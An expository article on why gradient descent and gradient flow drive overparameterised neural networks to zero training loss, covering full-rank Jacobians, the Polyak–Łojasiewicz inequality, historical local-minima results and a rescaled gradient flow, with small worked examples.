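# Whether gradient descent reaches zero training loss in overparameterised networks: full-rank Jacobians in continuous and discrete time

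## The training problem, its Jacobian and the two kinds of training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Supervised training searches for parameter values that make the network's outputs on a set of examples match known answers, called targets. A training algorithm measures the mismatch as a single number, the loss, and changes the parameters in small steps that lower it. A network is *overparameterised* if it has more parameters than there are target numbers to match. Many networks are, and training often brings their loss to zero or very near it. This is surprising at first, because the loss is a hilly function of the parameters, and one would expect a procedure that only moves downhill to end at a local minimum well above zero.

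One explanation for why overparameterised networks reach zero training loss uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. According to this argument, if the Jacobian keeps full rank throughout training, then training that moves downhill on the loss can stop only at zero loss. The precise definitions determine what the argument proves and whether it applies to training in continuous or discrete time.

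### Outputs, targets and loss

Take n training examples and a network with q outputs for each, and keep the examples fixed, so that only the parameters vary. The parameters form a vector θ of p real numbers. Write the outputs for all n examples one under the other, and the result is a single vector f(θ) with qn entries; the targets, in the same order, make up a vector y. The residual is r(θ) = f(θ) − y, and the squared loss is

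L(θ) = ½‖r(θ)‖²,

half the sum of the squared errors. It is zero exactly when every output equals its target, and a θ with that property is an *interpolating solution*. To find one is to solve qn equations in p unknowns, which is how Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, set the problem up.

A network is overparameterised when p ≥ qn. The definition reflects a rule of thumb that *Fit without fear* (2021) applies to neural networks: a system with more unknowns than equations usually has a solution. There are usually many solutions. Liu and colleagues point out that when p > qn, they typically form a curved surface of dimension p − qn, so none of them is isolated.

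With p < qn, the outputs can cover at most a p-dimensional surface in qn-dimensional space, which misses almost every target vector. Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks*, conclude that a network of this size cannot fit generic data exactly. Class labels can be an exception because they come from a finite list, and a p-dimensional surface can curve through every point on a finite list. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, built networks of ReLU units (units that return max(z, 0)) that memorise any n reasonably well separated points with roughly √n parameters, although the weights need very many bits to write down. The Jacobian argument does not cover networks this small, because a matrix with fewer than qn columns cannot have rank qn.

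Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2024), in *Gradient flow in parameter space is equivalent to linear interpolation*, write D for the Jacobian, K for p and QN for qn. They also divide the squared loss by the number of examples, n, which leaves the minima in the same place but slows gradient flow by a factor of n. A time s in their equations therefore corresponds to a time s/n for L, and a step size η for L corresponds to nη for their loss.

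### The Jacobian, its rank and its singular values

The Jacobian J(θ) is the qn × p matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of the i-th training output with respect to the j-th parameter. To first order, a small parameter change dθ changes the outputs by J dθ. J has full rank when its rank is qn. In that case, every small change in the outputs comes from some small change in the parameters.

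A network with three parameters is enough to see this. It takes two inputs x₁ and x₂, forms the hidden value ax₁ + bx₂, and multiplies it by c. Train it on the two examples (1, 0) and (0, 1). The outputs are ca and cb, so qn = 2 and p = 3, and the Jacobian is

```
J = | c  0  a |        at a = b = c = 1:    J = | 1  0  1 |
    | 0  c  b |                                 | 0  1  1 |
```

Neither row of the numerical matrix is a multiple of the other, so the matrix has full rank of 2. A small increase in a changes only the first output, a small increase in b changes only the second, and a small increase in c changes both.

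The singular values of J measure how close it is to losing rank. As dθ ranges over all parameter changes of length at most one, the resulting output changes fill an ellipse whose half-axes have lengths equal to the singular values. In this example, they are √3 in the direction (1, 1), where the two outputs move together, and 1 in the direction (1, −1), where they move apart. An output change of length ε in the least responsive direction needs a parameter change of length ε/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value. This length grows without bound as σ approaches zero, and J loses rank when σ reaches zero.

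The square matrix JJᵀ, called the *tangent kernel*, contains the same information. Its entries are the inner products between the parameter gradients of pairs of outputs. In the numerical example, its rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its eigenvalues are 3 and 1, the squares of the singular values of J. The tangent kernel is invertible exactly when J has full rank.

For general values of the three parameters, the eigenvalues are a² + b² + c² and c². So σ = |c|, and the *rank-deficient set*, where J does not have full rank, is the plane c = 0. At the point (1, 1, 0) on that plane, both outputs are zero and both rows of J are (0, 0, 1), so to first order any small parameter change moves both outputs by the same amount. If the targets are 1 and −1, such a change brings one output closer to its target and moves the other equally far from its own, so the gradient of the loss is zero. The loss at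 this point is 1, even though the parameters (1, −1, 1) fit the targets exactly.

The example generalises through the chain rule, which gives the gradient of the squared loss as ∇L = Jᵀr. If J has full rank, Jᵀr is zero only when r is zero. Chen and Muñoz Ewald conclude that when training of an overparameterised network reaches a stationary point, either the network interpolates its data or J is rank-deficient.

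### Gradient flow and gradient descent

Training in continuous time is *gradient flow*, the differential equation

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ),

under which the parameters slide down the loss at every instant in the steepest direction. A standard theorem on differential equations, which Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, restate for this purpose, guarantees a unique path from any starting point as long as the gradient does not change too abruptly (formally, as long as it is locally Lipschitz continuous). The theorem leaves open that the path might run off to infinity in finite time. For a loss that cannot go below zero this does not happen: the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so the squared speed of the parameters adds up to at most the starting loss L(θ₀), and by time T they have travelled a distance of at most √(T·L(θ₀)).

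ReLU networks violate the smoothness condition because max(z, 0) has a kink at zero. Chen and Muñoz Ewald smooth the kink, but acknowledge that the resulting flow might depend on the choice of smoothing.

No computer runs gradient flow. What computers run is some version of *gradient descent*,

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

with a positive step size η. The two are close relatives. Over a short time η a path of the flow moves from θ(t) to

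θ(t + η) ≈ θ(t) + η·dθ/dt = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

and the right-hand side is one step of gradient descent. Numerical analysts know this recipe, in which one follows the tangent for a time η and then looks up the slope afresh, as Euler's method. Gradient descent is therefore the Euler discretisation of gradient flow, with k steps standing for a time kη. In practice most training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step (stochastic gradient descent), often with further refinements such as momentum. Gradient descent in the plain sense uses the whole training set every time.

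Gradient descent can be a poor approximation to gradient flow. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, illustrate the gap with the equation dx/dt = kx, whose solution grows like e^(kt), while Euler's method with unit steps gives (1 + k)^t. The case that matters for training has negative k. For example, the one-parameter loss (3/2)x² has second derivative 3, so gradient flow shrinks x by the factor e^(−3t), which is about 0.050 at time 1. Gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 3η at each step. With η = 0.1, ten steps leave a factor of 0.028, which is not very different. With η = 0.5, the multiplier is −0.5, so x switches sides of the minimum at each step but still converges to it. With η = 0.7, the multiplier is −1.1, so x moves further from the minimum at each step, even though gradient flow would converge on the same loss.

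The threshold in this example is a second derivative of 2/η. With many parameters the corresponding quantity is the *sharpness*, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of L. Sharpness is defined at a single point, but proofs about gradient descent usually need a *smoothness constant*, which bounds how fast the gradient changes over a whole region. For the squared loss the Hessian is JᵀJ plus a sum of the second-derivative matrices of the outputs, each multiplied by its residual. At an interpolating solution the residuals are zero, so the Hessian is JᵀJ and the sharpness equals the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel. The three-parameter network with both targets equal to 1 has an interpolating solution at (1, 1, 1) with sharpness 3. It has another at (10, 10, 0.1), where the sharpness is about 200 and σ is only 0.1. A step size that works at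 the first solution may be far too large at the second.

In 2021, when Elkabetz and Cohen wrote, researchers still did not know how closely gradient flow matches gradient descent on real networks. Theorists like the flow because they can analyse it with the theory of differential equations, but this analysis alone cannot give the number of steps a computer needs. It also leaves out behaviour that has no continuous counterpart. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, stress that gradient flow cannot reproduce the back-and-forth jumps that gradient descent makes once the sharpness reaches 2/η.

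### Convex in the outputs, not in the parameters

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global one, so gradient descent with a suitable step size cannot get trapped. The squared loss ½‖f − y‖² is a convex function of the outputs f, with its minimum at f = y. If the algorithm could move the outputs directly, convexity would be enough to explain why it reaches zero loss.

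But the algorithm moves the parameters, and the map from parameters to outputs can make the loss non-convex in the parameters. In the small network with both targets equal to 1, the parameters (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) both give zero loss. Their midpoint is the origin, where both outputs are zero and the loss is 1. A convex function cannot rise between two of its minima, so this loss is not convex. The gradient also vanishes at the origin, so neither gradient flow nor gradient descent leaves it if started there.

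Liu and colleagues show that the loss of an overparameterised network is typically non-convex even near a solution. This differs from classical problems, with fewer parameters than targets, where minima are typically isolated and the loss is convex in some small region around each. The minimisers of a convex function on a convex region form a convex set, but the interpolating solutions of a nonlinear network typically form a curved surface, which is not convex. In the three-parameter network, the solutions are the points (1/c, 1/c, c), which form a hyperbola, so the loss is not convex on any ball around a solution, however small.

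Training only the last layer would make the problem convex, since the outputs are linear in that layer's weights. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) note this in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, and also note that training the last layer gives a different function from training the inner layer.

### Existence, convergence and speed

Whether an interpolating solution exists, whether training converges to one, and how fast it converges are separate questions. Much of the confusion about zero training loss comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

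Whether a network can fit the data exactly depends on the network and the data, not on the training algorithm. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) construct an exact solution for a simple case. They project n distinct inputs, each with d coordinates, onto a line chosen so that no two land on the same spot, and place one ReLU threshold just before each projected point. The outputs of the n ReLU units on the n points then form a triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal. Such a matrix is invertible, so solving one linear system gives output weights that match any targets. The network has 2n + d parameters, made up of d projection weights, n thresholds and n output weights. Chen and Moore also write down exact solutions for certain deep networks, but warn that gradient descent might fail to find them. *Memorization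 capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) studies how small a deep ReLU network can be and still memorise any n labelled points.

Alongside their construction, Zhang and colleagues ran experiments which showed, surprisingly, that training finds such solutions easily. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so that the pictures carried no information about the labels. They then trained standard image networks of 1.2 to 1.7 million parameters (more than the 500,000 target numbers) with stochastic gradient descent, without changing the training settings. The networks learned the random labels of between 99.3 and 100 per cent of the training images, but did no better than chance on new images. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small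 constant factor, and the networks could also fit images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, with nearly 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels. Training failed in at least one case, when a small version of the network AlexNet did not converge on random labels with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

These figures are limited evidence about zero loss, because a network classifies an image correctly whenever its largest output is the one for the right class, even if its outputs don't equal the targets. The experiments also used random batches and momentum, which plain gradient descent does not use. Still, they made it hard to believe that training succeeds only because real data are orderly.

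They left two things unexplained. The first is why the same networks, when trained on true labels, do well on new images even though they can evidently memorise anything. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) is a recent treatment of that puzzle. The second is why the optimisation is so easy. Zhang and colleagues concluded that this must have a different cause, because optimisation stays easy even when generalisation is impossible. Du and colleagues took up the second puzzle. They objected to the popular answer that large networks have enough capacity to fit all the labels, because the existence of a fitting network does not explain why an algorithm that starts from random parameters should reach it.

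Convergence here means that the loss tends to zero as training goes on. Gradient flow never reaches zero loss in finite time unless it starts there, because two different paths of the flow cannot meet and a solution is already a motionless path of its own. Convergence can be fast or slow. Consider a single parameter θ that starts at 1, with a single target of 0. If the output is θ, gradient flow gives a loss of ½e^(−2t), about one billionth at time 10. If the output is θ³, the loss is ½(1 + 12t)^(−3/2), which also tends to zero but is still about 0.0004 at time 10. The second case is slower because its Jacobian, 3θ², tends to zero as θ approaches the solution. An exponential decrease like the first is called *linear* convergence. For gradient descent, this means that the loss shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step, so the number of steps needed to bring it below ε grows only like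 log(1/ε). Du and colleagues proved linear convergence for sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer.

Advocates of the full-rank argument have proposed it as an answer to the convergence question for both kinds of training. Chen and Moore prove that J has full rank for a simple class of networks whenever the input vectors are linearly independent. They infer that gradient flow drives the network to zero loss, and that "numerical gradient descent does not significantly diverge from this behavior".

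## How a full-rank Jacobian drives the loss to zero in continuous time

For gradient flow, the argument from a full-rank Jacobian J to zero loss takes a few lines of calculus. Some steps require only that J has full rank, while others require its smallest singular value σ to stay above a fixed positive number throughout training.

### Where the flow can stop

If J has full rank at a stationary point, the residual r is zero there. The gradient Jᵀr is the sum of the rows of J weighted by the residuals, and linearly independent rows sum to zero only if every weight is zero. This step assumes only that J has full rank at that point.

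Chen and Muñoz Ewald extend the argument beyond squared error to any loss whose only minima, as a function of the outputs, are exact fits. But the argument applies only if a stationary point exists. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, compares predicted probabilities with the labels, and no finite outputs can assign probability one to a single class. If the labels do assign probability one to a single class and J has full rank everywhere, the loss has no stationary point and the parameters never come to rest.

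Losing rank stops the flow only if the residual also lies in a direction v with Jᵀv = 0. Liu and colleagues show that some choice of targets always makes this happen. At a point θ₀ where J loses rank, take a nonzero v with Jᵀv = 0 and set y = f(θ₀) − v. The residual is then v, so the gradient vanishes while the loss is positive. Full rank at θ₀ is therefore necessary and sufficient to rule out a stationary point with positive loss there for every choice of targets. For particular targets, full rank may not be needed. Suppose a training set contains the same photograph twice, with the same label. Two rows of J are identical, so J never has full rank. But the two copies always have equal residuals, so the residual has no component in the missing direction, in which one output rises and the other falls.

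### Claims about local minima in the 1990s

The argument goes back to Poston and co-authors (1991) and to Yu and Chen's *On the local minima free condition of backpropagation learning* (1995). Both studied backpropagation, which computes ∇L layer by layer using the chain rule. Yu and Chen considered n distinct input patterns and a network with one hidden layer of n − 1 sigmoidal units, whose outputs rise smoothly from 0 to 1, plus one dummy unit. They concluded that every equilibrium above the minimum loss is unstable, so a small change to the weights can send training away from it.

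Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, explain why the number of hidden units matters. They use the m × n matrix Z, which contains the outputs of m hidden units on the n examples. With one output per example, the network's outputs are linear in the last layer's weights, so their derivatives with respect to those weights are the entries of Z. Zᵀ is therefore a block of columns of J, and if Z has rank n, J has full rank too. From such a point, changing only the last layer's weights gives a descending path to zero loss, so the point is not a bad local minimum.

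However, Z can lose rank. If all the hidden weights are zero, each hidden unit returns the same value on every example, and Z has rank one at most. Li and colleagues prove that for a class of smooth activation functions almost every choice of weights gives full rank, so a small change to the hidden weights can restore it. But this change may raise the loss slightly, and the descending path from the new point can then leave the neighbourhood before the loss drops below its value at the old point. The old point may therefore still be a local minimum.

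Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999), in *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*, found a region of local minima with nonzero error in a network with three hidden units trained on the four patterns of the exclusive-or problem, where researchers had assumed there were none. They also showed that the original proof that none existed holds only under an unusual definition of a local minimum. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, showed that wide networks can have bad local minima too. They had first conjectured the opposite and proved it for one and two examples, but the proof failed for three examples and three hidden units, which led them to a counterexample. One of their theorems covers a hidden layer of sigmoidal units and five or more examples with a single input coordinate. However wide the layer, for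 almost all inputs there is a positive-measure set of targets that produces bad local minima.

Part of the old claim still holds. Li and colleagues prove that, for any continuous activation function, the loss has no bad *basin* if the last hidden layer has at least n units and there is a coordinate in which all the inputs differ. A bad basin is a region of constant loss, above the global minimum, surrounded by points with higher loss. But for a single hidden layer with n − 1 units, they construct data for which the loss has a bad strict local minimum. *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2017) extends Yu and Chen's setting to deep networks with one layer wider than the number of training points, and shows that a large class of these networks' local minima is global.

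The counterexamples are consistent with the stationary-point argument because all their bad minima lie in the rank-deficient set. For the smooth wide networks that Li and colleagues treat, this set has measure zero, so a random starting point almost surely misses it. This does not guarantee that the flow avoids the set later. Ding and colleagues stress that their result does not make wide networks hard to train, but that the absence of bad local minima may be the wrong explanation for why training them works. A better explanation has to account for the path the parameters take during training.

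### The rate at which the loss falls

Along the flow the parameters move with velocity −Jᵀr, so the residual obeys

dr/dt = J dθ/dt = −JJᵀr.

The loss therefore changes at the rate

dL/dt = rᵀ dr/dt = −rᵀJJᵀr = −‖Jᵀr‖².

To compare this with the loss itself, split r into components along the eigenvectors of the tangent kernel. Each component adds its square times its eigenvalue to ‖Jᵀr‖², and no eigenvalue is smaller than σ². Hence ‖Jᵀr‖² ≥ σ²‖r‖² = 2σ²L, and

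dL/dt ≤ −2σ²L.

This inequality holds at every moment, with whatever value σ has at that moment. If J has full rank, σ is positive and the loss strictly falls for as long as it is above zero. Full rank alone gives no more than this, and a quantity can fall for ever without reaching zero. Dividing by L and integrating shows what else the argument needs:

L(t) ≤ L(0) · exp(−2 ∫₀ᵗ σ(s)² ds).

The right-hand side tends to zero only if the integral grows without limit. If σ shrinks fast enough, the integral stays bounded even though σ is always positive.

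A uniform bound removes the problem. If σ ≥ σ* > 0 at all times, the integral is at least σ*²t, and

L(t) ≤ e^(−2σ*²t) L(0).

In a single theorem in *On Non-Approximability of Zero Loss Global L^2 Minimizers by Gradient Descent*, Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2023) assume full rank to show that a stationary point is a global minimum, and a uniform lower bound on the kernel to prove convergence. The bound only needs to hold from some time onwards, since the exponential decay can start then.

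The proof by Du and colleagues for networks with one wide hidden layer uses the same central idea. It mainly shows that the kernel JJᵀ stays positive definite throughout training, and they also sketch how to extend it to deep networks. The columns of J fall into blocks, one for each layer, and JJᵀ is the sum of the matrices that the blocks contribute. None of these matrices has a negative eigenvalue, so a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of any one of them also holds for JJᵀ. Yu and Chen's focus on the hidden layer's outputs amounts to using the last layer's block in this way.

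### How far the parameters travel

The same uniform bound limits the length of the path. The parameters move at speed ‖Jᵀr‖, while the size of the residual changes at the rate

d‖r‖/dt = −‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖ ≤ −σ*‖Jᵀr‖,

where the last step uses ‖Jᵀr‖ ≥ σ*‖r‖ once more. So for each unit of distance that the parameters cover, ‖r‖ drops by at least σ*. It starts at ‖r(0)‖ and cannot go below zero, which means that the whole path, over infinite time, has length at most

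‖r(0)‖/σ*.

Because the path has finite length, the parameters converge to a point. The loss L is continuous and tends to zero along the path, so it is zero at that point. The argument therefore proves that an interpolating solution exists within ‖r(0)‖/σ* of the start, without assuming that the network can fit the data. The same bound, applied from time t onwards, shows that the remaining distance to the limit is at most ‖r(t)‖/σ*, which shrinks at least as fast as e^(−σ*²t).

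The length estimate shows that the parameters converge under Chen and Muñoz Ewald's uniform bound, although they remark that convergence may fail. Without such a bound, the loss can tend to zero while the parameters diverge, as in their one-parameter example with output θ/(θ² + 1) and target 0. From any start above 1, θ grows without limit, roughly as (4t)^(1/4), and the loss falls towards zero like 1/(4√t). J is nonzero all along the path but tends to zero.

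Because of the length estimate, σ only needs to be bounded below in a ball around the starting point. Suppose that σ ≥ σ* inside the ball of radius ‖r(0)‖/σ*. While the flow is in this ball, its path is shorter than the radius, because some residual always remains, so it never reaches the boundary. Liu and colleagues build their theory on such balls, and most convergence proofs for wide networks also work by finding a ball in which the kernel stays well away from singular and showing that training converges before the parameters can leave it.

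### A linear model and a small network

For example, suppose a linear model has output θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and is trained on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2). Its Jacobian is the constant matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the tangent kernel has eigenvalues 1 and 4. If training starts at θ = (0, 0) and both targets equal 1, then r(0) = (−1, −1) and L(0) = 1. The residuals evolve separately, as −e^(−t) and −e^(−4t), so the loss is ½(e^(−2t) + e^(−8t)). Since σ* = 1, the general bound on the loss is e^(−2t).

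| Time | Loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.0092 | 0.0183 |
| 5 | 0.000023 | 0.000045 |

The second example is fitted almost at once. From then on the loss is nearly half the bound, because half of the initial loss was in the slow direction. The bound would have been exact if all of the initial loss had been in that direction. The parameters end at (1, ½) after travelling about 1.21, which is slightly more than the straight-line distance of 1.12 and less than the guaranteed maximum of √2 ≈ 1.41.

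In a linear model J is constant, so full rank is equivalent to a uniform bound. In the three-parameter network with outputs ca and cb, σ = |c| can change during training. The flow equations are da/dt = −cr₁, db/dt = −cr₂ and dc/dt = −(ar₁ + br₂), so a² + b² − c² stays constant. If the flow starts at (a, b, c) = (0, 0, 1), this constant is −1. Then c² = 1 + a² + b² for all time, so σ never falls below 1 and the loss is at most e^(−2t)L(0). With both targets equal to 1, the flow ends at a = b = 1/√2 and c = √2, about 1.08 from the start. The guaranteed upper bound on this distance is √2, as in the linear model, even though this loss is not convex and has a stationary point with positive loss at the origin.

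### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

The inequality ‖Jᵀr‖² ≥ 2σ²L, which carried the whole argument, is an instance of a condition that optimisation theorists know well. A loss with minimum zero satisfies the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality*, or PL inequality, with a positive constant μ if

½‖∇L‖² ≥ μL.

In words, the gradient can be small only where the loss is small. Since ∇L = Jᵀr, the squared loss satisfies it with μ = σ² at every point where J has full rank. Liu and colleagues prove this and call the version that holds on a region, instead of everywhere, PL*. (In their definition they leave out the factor ½, which changes constants but nothing else.)

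The inequality appeared in print at least three times in 1963. Boris Polyak, writing in Russian, gave it as a condition under which gradient descent converges at a linear rate. Leżański, in German, used such a condition for gradient methods in infinite-dimensional spaces. Stanisław Łojasiewicz, in French, showed that every real-analytic function satisfies an inequality of this type near each critical point, though possibly with a different exponent. The exponent strongly affects how fast the loss falls. For the output θ³ with target 0, ‖∇L‖² is proportional to L^(5/3) instead of L, so the loss falls only like a power of time.

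The name is much more recent than the inequality. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, showed that the inequality is weaker than the main conditions proposed over the previous 25 years to prove linear convergence. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, recall that they started by asking which assumption gives the simplest proof that gradient descent converges linearly on least squares. The textbook assumption is strong convexity, under which a function curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. A strongly convex function has only one minimum, whereas least squares with spare parameters has many. One conference rejected the 2016 paper, partly because its reviewers had found an error. A second accepted it, and it has since been cited several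 thousand times.

The retrospective also compares the PL inequality with related conditions, for functions whose gradient does not change too abruptly. Strong convexity implies the PL inequality, as do several conditions of intermediate strength. The inequality is equivalent to the *error bound* that Luo and Tseng studied in 1993, which requires the size of the gradient to be at least proportional to the distance from the nearest minimiser. It implies *quadratic growth*, which requires the loss to rise at least in proportion to the square of that distance. The reverse implication fails, and quadratic growth does not guarantee linear convergence. Karimi and colleagues highlight a two-dimensional function they call the "toilet flush", which satisfies the PL inequality even though the downhill direction sometimes points away from the solution. Gradient descent still converges linearly on it.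 This is useful for overparameterised networks, where the route to an interpolating solution need not be direct.

The general form of the inequality has L − L* on the right, where L* is the minimum loss. Linear least squares always satisfies this form, even with more targets than parameters, with μ equal to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian. Gradient flow then converges exponentially to the best available fit, which may be poor. In the argument for zero loss, full rank therefore both provides μ and lets us compare the loss with zero instead of an unknown L*.

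### Small constants and bad regions

Karimi and colleagues' 2016 paper lists objections to the PL inequality, one of which is that μ can be tiny. Francis Bach had pointed out at a workshop in 2015 that an exponential rate with a very small constant can be worse, for any realistic number of steps, than the slower-looking rate that convexity alone provides. For example, a linear model might have kernel eigenvalues 1 and 0.000001, with initial residuals of 1 and 0.001 in the corresponding directions. The loss starts at about ½ and is below one millionth by time 7, but the PL bound is still almost exactly ½ at that time and doesn't halve until about time 350,000. Full rank with a very small σ is therefore enough to prove convergence, but the bound can greatly overestimate how long training takes.

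Another objection is that the PL inequality is hard to verify. A strongly convex function stays strongly convex when any convex function is added to it, but the sum of two functions that satisfy the PL inequality may not satisfy it. The inequality is easier to check for a network's squared loss than for most functions, because the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ at any point gives a valid μ there. It is hard, however, to compute this eigenvalue for every point on the training path before training.

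The most serious objection for deep learning is that the inequality cannot hold everywhere. It makes every stationary point a global minimum, but the losses of standard networks have other stationary points, as the loss of the three-parameter network does at the origin. The retrospective also reports recent results showing that an infinitely differentiable function that satisfies the inequality everywhere is linear least squares after a smooth change of coordinates, and network losses are not that simple. Researchers therefore prove local versions, on a region that contains the path. According to Karimi and colleagues, the early local versions needed great width, exact interpolation and the squared loss, and later work has relaxed each of these requirements.

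Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*. They study which penalties on the parameters don't change which interpolating solution gradient flow reaches, so they first need to show that it reaches one. They assume only that σ stays above a positive constant, and the largest singular value below another, on an open region that contains all the interpolating solutions and that the flow never leaves. They then prove exponential convergence in a footnote. To support the assumption, they argue that σ is close to a positive limit at a random start in a very wide network, and that continuity extends the bound to a neighbourhood. They also measured σ along training paths.

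Continuity guarantees the bound only near the start, so the evidence for it along the rest of the path comes mostly from the measurements. The assumption is also stronger than convergence requires. The three-parameter network violates it, because c can be arbitrarily close to zero in the interpolating solutions (1/c, 1/c, c), so σ = |c| has no positive lower bound over them. The flow from (0, 0, 1) still converges exponentially because it stays away from the solutions with c near zero.

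## A rescaled gradient flow that moves the outputs in a straight line

Under gradient flow the residual obeys dr/dt = −JJᵀr, so the tangent kernel JJᵀ determines how fast each part of the error shrinks, and a small σ can make training very slow. *Global L^2 Minimization at Uniform Exponential Rate via Geometrically Adapted Gradient Descent* (Chen, 2023) changes the flow so that the kernel no longer appears in this equation. While J has full rank, the outputs of the new flow move in a straight line toward their targets, at a rate that does not depend on σ. Chen and Muñoz Ewald later connected the new flow to the ordinary one through a continuous family of flows, and in this sense they call gradient flow equivalent to linear interpolation.

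### The rescaled flow

When the parameters move with velocity dθ/ds, the outputs move with velocity J dθ/ds. Suppose we want the outputs to move with velocity −r, directly towards the targets. If J has full rank and p > qn, infinitely many parameter velocities achieve this, and the pseudoinverse of J gives the shortest.

The *pseudoinverse* A⁺ of a matrix A equals the ordinary inverse when A is invertible, and otherwise undoes A as far as possible. If A = UΣVᵀ is a singular value decomposition, then A⁺ = VΣ⁺Uᵀ, where Σ⁺ is the transpose of Σ with each nonzero singular value replaced by its reciprocal. For instance, the pseudoinverse of diag(2, 0) is diag(½, 0). Equivalently, A⁺ is the only matrix for which AA⁺A = A, A⁺AA⁺ = A⁺, and both AA⁺ and A⁺A are symmetric.

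The rescaled flow is

dθ/ds = −(JᵀJ)⁺∇L.

It needs a pseudoinverse because JᵀJ is a p × p matrix of rank at most qn, which has no inverse when p > qn. Since ∇L = Jᵀr and (JᵀJ)⁺Jᵀ = J⁺, the velocity is −J⁺r. With full rank, J⁺ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹, and therefore

df/ds = −JJᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r = −r = −(f − y).

Chen derives this flow geometrically. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss falls fastest per unit of distance, so it depends on how one measures distance. Ordinary gradient flow uses the Euclidean length of the parameter change, a choice Chen calls ad hoc. He instead measures a parameter change by how far it moves the outputs, and excludes directions that leave the outputs unchanged.

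### The straight line to the targets

The equation for the outputs has the solution

f(s) = y + e^(−s)(f(0) − y),

so the loss is exactly e^(−2s)L(0). For the ordinary flow, the full-rank argument gave only an upper bound on the loss. Here it gives the loss itself, and Chen uses it to state in advance when training can stop: the loss reaches ε at time ½ log(L(0)/ε). A millionfold reduction takes about 6.9 units of time for every network, dataset and starting point, provided that J keeps full rank and the flow does not break down along the way. (Dividing the loss by n, as Chen does, multiplies these times by n.)

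Chen and Muñoz Ewald then change the time variable to t = 1 − e^(−s), which runs from 0 towards 1 as s runs from 0 to infinity. The solution becomes

f = (1 − t)f(0) + ty,

which is a straight line covered at constant speed. For a classifier trained with squared loss, with one target vector per class, any two examples of the same class have outputs whose difference shrinks by the factor 1 − t. Each class contracts to a single point.

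In the linear model from the preceding section, the ordinary flow fits one example much sooner than the other, so the outputs follow a curved path. Under the rescaled flow, both outputs rise together from 0 to 1. At time 1 the loss is 0.135 under the rescaled flow and 0.068 under the ordinary flow, so rescaling does not always speed up training. It helps when the kernel has small eigenvalues. If the whole error of a linear model lies in a direction with eigenvalue 0.000001, the rescaled flow halves the loss in 0.35 units of time, while the ordinary flow takes about 350,000.

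### A family of flows with the same stationary points

For each α between 0 and 1, Chen and Muñoz Ewald define a flow

dθ/ds = −[α(JᵀJ)⁺ + (1 − α)I]∇L,

where I is the identity matrix. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary gradient flow and α = 1 gives the rescaled flow. With full rank, the outputs follow

df/ds = −[αI + (1 − α)JJᵀ]r,

so at each moment the part of the residual along a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks at the rate α + (1 − α)λ. Halfway along the family, eigenvalues of 1 and 0.000001 give rates of 1 and about ½.

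All these flows have the same stationary points. For α below 1, the matrix in brackets in the first equation is positive definite, so it cannot map a nonzero gradient to zero. For α = 1, the matrix is (JᵀJ)⁺, which maps a vector to zero only if J does. The gradient Jᵀr is a combination of the rows of J, so it is perpendicular to every such vector, and a nonzero gradient again gives a nonzero velocity. Chen had already proved that the two ends of the family share their stationary points.

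The proof does not assume full rank, and it holds for any loss that depends on the parameters only through the outputs, so rescaling cannot remove a bad stationary point. The three-parameter network with outputs ca and cb has one at the origin, and every flow in the family that starts there stays there.

### Different speeds, paths and limits

The equivalence means that one can deform the ordinary flow into the rescaled flow without creating or destroying stationary points. It does not imply that the two flows behave alike between those points or end at the same one.

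The speeds of the two flows differ most where σ is small. Chen describes regions that trap the ordinary flow for a long time even though J has full rank there. If ‖Jᵀr‖ is at most ε‖r‖ throughout a region, the parameters move at a speed of at most ε‖r‖, so crossing a stretch of length ℓ takes at least ℓ/(ε‖r‖), with ‖r‖ measured on entry. With ℓ = ‖r‖ = 1 and ε = 0.001, that is 1,000 units of time. The rescaled flow keeps the outputs on schedule by moving the parameters faster, at speeds of up to ‖r‖/σ. But if σ ≥ σ* throughout, the bound on the total distance the parameters travel is ‖r(0)‖/σ* for both flows. Part of the gain therefore comes from rescaling time, and an algorithm that takes finite steps still has to follow the fast-moving parameters.

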